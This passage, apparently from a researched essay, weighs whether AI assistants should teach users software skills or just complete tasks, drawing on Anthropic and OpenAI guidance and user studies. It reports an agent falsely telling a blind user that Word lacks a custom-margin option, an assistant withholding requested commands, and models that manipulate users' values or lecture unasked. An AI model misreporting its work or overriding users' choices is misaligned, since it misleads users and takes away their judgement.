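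Askell and colleagues warn against both paternalism and technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but they offer no formula for weighing the two concerns. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, partly because it believes that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more widely. For example, a model trained to "always offer a lesson" might come to treat every user as a pupil.

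OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken alone, this value could justify a lot of teaching.

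OpenAI's rule about skills is much narrower, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). If a request conflicts with learning a skill the user has said they want to acquire, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together. OpenAI also tells the model not to turn requests for help into unwanted lectures.

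*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's worry that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants will replace the person's judgement with its own. The model may point out something the user has overlooked and help them reconsider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

For the stock list, the two companies' guidance mostly leads to the same behaviour. A manager who has never mentioned learning gets the coloured cells, and one who has said "I'm trying to get better at Excel" gets a choice. Anthropic's guidance leaves more room for inference. If the manager mentions a job interview next week with an Excel test, Claude could reasonably offer to work through the task together, even though the manager hasn't asked to learn.

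A user's wish to learn may also be months old when they ask for a result. In an example from the Model Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts both ordering the cake immediately and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait before deciding. Similarly, an assistant could ask a manager who once wanted to learn Excel whether they just need the spreadsheet today.

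Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example is fairly easy because the user stated both wishes. Most people who ask for a coloured stock list don't say whether they also want to learn how to make one, and a model may not ask, since Gemini asked few questions even in the live coaching test. A rule that depends on a stated wish to learn won't help people who would have said yes if asked.

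Whether an assistant should teach also depends on the product it is used in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Anthropic also lets companies that build on Claude restrict its default behaviour. A training firm could therefore have a model coach every user, and an accounting firm could instruct the same model never to mention learning.

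Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. An assistant may fail to teach even when the user asks for instructions. In the blog post *AI is antithetical to learning*, a software developer (joladev, 2026) describes asking an assistant for the commands that look up a website's DNS records, which tell computers where to find the site. The assistant gave the records but not the commands. This is only one person's account, but the response clearly fails either company's standard, because the user had asked how to do it.

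### Learning modes that users switch on

Developers can offer a separate mode for people who want to learn, instead of guessing which users do. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. In this mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding before moving on, and users can turn the mode off at any time. Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other Claude users that August.

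Claude Code's learning output style is closer to software coaching. The agent writes most of the program but leaves marked gaps where the user can learn the most by writing a few lines themselves. This resembles GuidedCopilot with the roles partly reversed. An Excel version might import the data and format the table, then ask the manager to choose the cells for the rule.

Most of the evidence on whether such modes work is indirect. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving chatbot, much like study mode, seems to have avoided harm without improving exam results, and the teaching chatbot in the *AI Cosmos* trial did no better than an ordinary one. Usage figures from the companies wouldn't show whether the modes work, because people who switch on a learning mode already want to learn and would probably do better than average with any tool.

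*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants' default behavior, which is what people get if they never open such a mode. It measures how well assistants support human agency in six ways, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Language models wrote the test questions and graded the answers.

Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied a good deal between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding the manipulation of users' values. More capable models didn't consistently do better, so there is little reason to expect models to start encouraging learning just because they improve at other things. Still, the models date from 2025 or earlier, before either company's current guidance. A high score for encouraging learning isn't always good for the user, since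 an assistant could get one by teaching people who wanted only an answer.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million real conversations to measure how often Claude undermines people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. But someone can lose the ability to use Excel without any of this happening, so the analysis can't show whether assistants are reducing people's skill with software.

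### The case for doing what the user asked

The manager knows things about their own life that the assistant doesn't. They may be changing jobs next month, or already spending their evenings learning Spanish. They are in the best position to judge whether an hour is better spent learning conditional formatting or doing something else. An assistant that teaches anyway puts its own guess about what is good for them above theirs.

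OpenAI has a further reason for caution because so many people use its models. It argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey, rather than following them, the company would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Similarly, if every assistant from one company insisted on teaching spreadsheets, that company would be deciding how millions of people spend part of their working day.

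The best reply is that no default is neutral, because an assistant that silently finishes every task also affects what millions of people know, and its developer chose that behaviour too. Finishing a task without teaching also respects the user's choice only if the user had one, and a manager who has never heard of conditional formatting can't decide against learning it.

This reply supports telling the manager about the feature, but not making them sit through a lesson. The assistant has several options between the two.

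| Response to "Colour the quantities above 40" | What it asks of the manager | What the manager could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Colours the cells and reports that they are done | Nothing | Nothing about how Excel did it |
| Adds "I used a conditional formatting rule, so the colours will update" | A few seconds of reading | That the feature exists and what it is for |
| Also adds "Would you like to see how to set one up?" | A few seconds to decide | The procedure, if they accept |
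| Asks before starting whether to do it together | An answer before any work happens | The procedure, if they accept |
| Starts a lesson | Several minutes | The procedure, if they stay |

Suppose one manager in ten would value a five-minute lesson. Giving the lesson to all ten would waste 45 minutes of the other nine's time, while offering it in a sentence that takes five seconds to read would waste only 45 seconds. The objection about time is therefore much weaker against offers than against unrequested lessons.

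Repeated offers to teach become a nuisance. Someone who hands over 20 tasks a day would soon stop reading the offers, much as people stop reading permission requests. An assistant should probably offer once for each feature that seems likely to be useful again, and remember a refusal.

### The case for offering to teach

The argument for offering to teach is that people may give up a skill one task at a time without deciding to. Breunig (2026), in *Using AI Without Losing Your Humanity*, describes hesitating before handing a task to AI, wondering whether to give up the skill, and then thinking that maybe it's fine "just this once". A busy manager may make the same choice every week for a year. Each choice is reasonable because the agent is faster that day, but the manager may never have considered whether they want to be able to use Excel at the end of the year.

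On the other hand, fifty identical choices are fairly good evidence of what someone wants. The assistant can't tell from the requests alone whether the manager has a settled preference or a habit. It can ask once, perhaps after the fifth similar request, whether the manager wants to learn the procedure, and mention that this might save time. If the manager declines, the assistant can complete the other forty-five requests without raising it again.

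People are also poor judges of what they have learned, as the students in the Turkish trial were. A manager who has watched an agent set up a dozen rules may feel sure they could do it themselves. But misjudging how much they have learned doesn't mean they have misjudged what is worth learning. A manager who says "I have no idea how it does that, and I don't care" has made no mistake for the assistant to correct. The assistant has more reason to speak up when the manager says "I've got the hang of this now" and is about to start a job that requires the skill.

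Loss of skill is harder to notice than failure to learn, because nothing goes wrong while the agent is available. The drop among the Polish endoscopists, if real, was found only because researchers compared examinations done without AI. An assistant could help users notice such a loss by occasionally inviting them to try a task unaided.

Yet not every lost skill matters. Breunig is more than happy to have traded good handwriting for typing, and slightly less happy to have learned less geography since getting Google Maps on a phone. Both skills declined for the same reason, but Breunig values them differently, and an assistant can't work out how much someone values a skill from how often they use a feature.

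The remaining argument for teaching is that somebody has to be able to step in when the agent fails. A warehouse therefore has good reason to keep people who understand its spreadsheets, but not every manager has to. If ten managers share the stock lists, one or two who can rebuild them may be enough. However, each of the ten may reasonably leave this to the others, so that nobody can do it. An assistant that talks to one person at a time is unlikely to notice. The employer can see the whole team, so it should decide who keeps the skill and give those people paid time to practise. It could then set up the assistant to coach them and operate the software for everyone else.

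This makes the developers' starting point seem about right. The assistant should do what the user asked, mention the feature it used when that is likely to be useful, and offer to teach without insisting. The guidance falls short on how to find out who wants to learn. A product could ask new users which programs, if any, they want to get better at, and let them change the answer later. A user might reasonably want to learn Photoshop but have the assistant do their spreadsheets, and an assistant would struggle to guess that.

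### What blind users wanted from an agent

People who use an agent for real work ask for both kinds of help. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. They used it for whatever they needed to do and followed its progress with a screen reader. Together they issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

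Acting mode especially appeals to these users because a task that takes a sighted person two clicks may require a blind person to move through a long series of menus by keyboard. In interviews after the three weeks, participants said they wanted to hand over tedious or technical jobs such as formatting, managing files and configuring the screen reader.

Participants also wanted help that let them do the work themselves. P6 said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." P3 sometimes only needed to know "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next". P5 wanted the agent to explain how a program is organised and guide them through the steps, so that "I can learn to do it myself the next time". Participants wanted the agent to explain its plan and ask before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings.

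Participants might have been less interested in learning the steps if the agent had been more reliable. OLLA ran on GPT-5 and fully completed 52.5% of the commands. Some participants stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures, and some kept the agent away from banking and passwords. Kodandaram and colleagues don't report how many of the eight wanted each kind of help, and they didn't test whether OLLA could teach anyone.

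But some of the requests would make sense even if the agent never made mistakes. Participants wanted to know what a chart showed or which options a dialog offered before deciding what to do. Finishing the task doesn't answer those questions. The same person may also want an agent to rename 30 files and, within the hour, to teach them how headings work in Word. This is a reason to let people choose between being taught and having the work done for each task, instead of sorting them into learners and delegators.

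### Whether operating skill is still worth having

Agents have improved a lot since GPT-5. If they soon operate most programs better than most people, learning the menus could become like learning to develop film, which some people enjoy but few need. On this view, users only need to know what they want and whether the agent produced it.

The clearest objection comes from work that people do by eye. Suppose a designer makes 20 small adjustments to the position of a poster's title before it looks right. Dragging the title takes two seconds each time, or 40 seconds in total. If each adjustment instead takes a request and a 15-second wait, the same work takes five minutes, even if the agent never misunderstands. The designer also has trouble describing the right distance, beyond "a little to the left", because they will recognise it only when they see it. Shneiderman's case for letting people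 act directly on visible objects still holds for this kind of work.

However, dragging a title takes almost no training. An agent could do the complicated part, such as separating the title from its background, and then give the designer a handle or slider for the final adjustment. The need for precision is therefore a better argument for keeping direct controls than for teaching every user where the menus are.

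Operating a program also teaches people what they can ask for. A designer who has used letter spacing can ask for a bit more of it, while one who doesn't know about it may ask for the title to "look more expensive" and have to sort through the agent's guesses. P10 had a similar problem with the ID numbers in the AskEase study. Agents could teach people some of this vocabulary by showing them labelled alternatives, but someone who has used the controls has a better idea of what else the program could have done.

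The other main reason for users to keep knowing how to operate the software is so they can recover when the agent fails. GPT-5 left 431 of the blind participants' commands partly done, completing an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps. In one case, it was supposed to save a Word document as a PDF, and it found the export option and chose the format but never clicked the final Save button. A user who knows the procedure could quickly finish the task, while one who doesn't might look for a file that doesn't exist.

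In another case, the agent reported that Word had no option for custom margins. Word does have one, behind a menu that the agent did not explore. Someone who had set a custom margin before would know the report was false, but another user might reasonably give up.

Newer agents make fewer mistakes like these, and a user whose agent fails can often try another. As agents take on larger jobs, basic operating skill may also become less useful for fixing their failures. A manager who can set up a colour rule would still need an expert to repair a 40-sheet workbook that an agent built and then broke. If basic skill does become less useful, a company would get more protection from a few experts than from a little training for everyone.

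Agents still often fail at operating specialist programs, so people who depend on those programs can't yet leave the work to an agent. For routine office work, people already have little practical reason to learn to operate a feature themselves unless they enjoy doing so, use it often or are responsible for fixing things. They have a much stronger reason to learn to judge the result, since somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

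### Learning to judge without learning to operate

Some skill at judging results clearly doesn't come from operating the software, as with the warehouse manager who spots the red 12. People who commission buildings, films and financial reports regularly find fault with work they couldn't have produced themselves.

But they are usually judging the work of people who can explain it, and they often pay someone with the relevant skill to check it. The manager has neither kind of help if no person understands how the sheet works. The Trio trial is another reason for doubt, because it suggests that people learn to spot errors partly by making them.

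That result doesn't prove that people must produce work to learn to judge it. The programmers who used AI missed practice at both finding errors and writing code, and they might have caught up if they had spent the time inspecting faulty programs. If the Polish endoscopists' decline was real, working by hand doesn't guarantee good judgement either.

An assistant could directly teach the manager to judge the result. It could provide two copies of the stock list that look identical, one coloured by a rule and the other by hand, and ask which will still be coloured correctly tomorrow. The manager would then change a quantity from 45 to 12 in both. The red disappears from that cell in the copy coloured by the rule and stays in the one coloured by hand. The exercise takes about a minute, and the manager learns the difference without opening the Conditional Formatting menu.

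They do have to type a number into a cell, though, and checking more complicated work requires them to operate the software more. To examine a spreadsheet properly, a person may need to filter a column, click on a total to see which cells it adds up, or compare two versions of a file. In Photoshop, they may need to hide a layer to see whether the agent altered the original photo underneath. Someone who can't do any of this has to trust what the agent says it did.

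Inspecting work this way takes far fewer skills than producing it, and those skills change less from task to task. Someone who delegates everything would probably gain more from half an hour learning to inspect the work than from the same time learning to build what the agent already builds. None of the trials described above tested this kind of training, so it isn't clear how well people would remember it or whether they would use it when a finished sheet looks fine.
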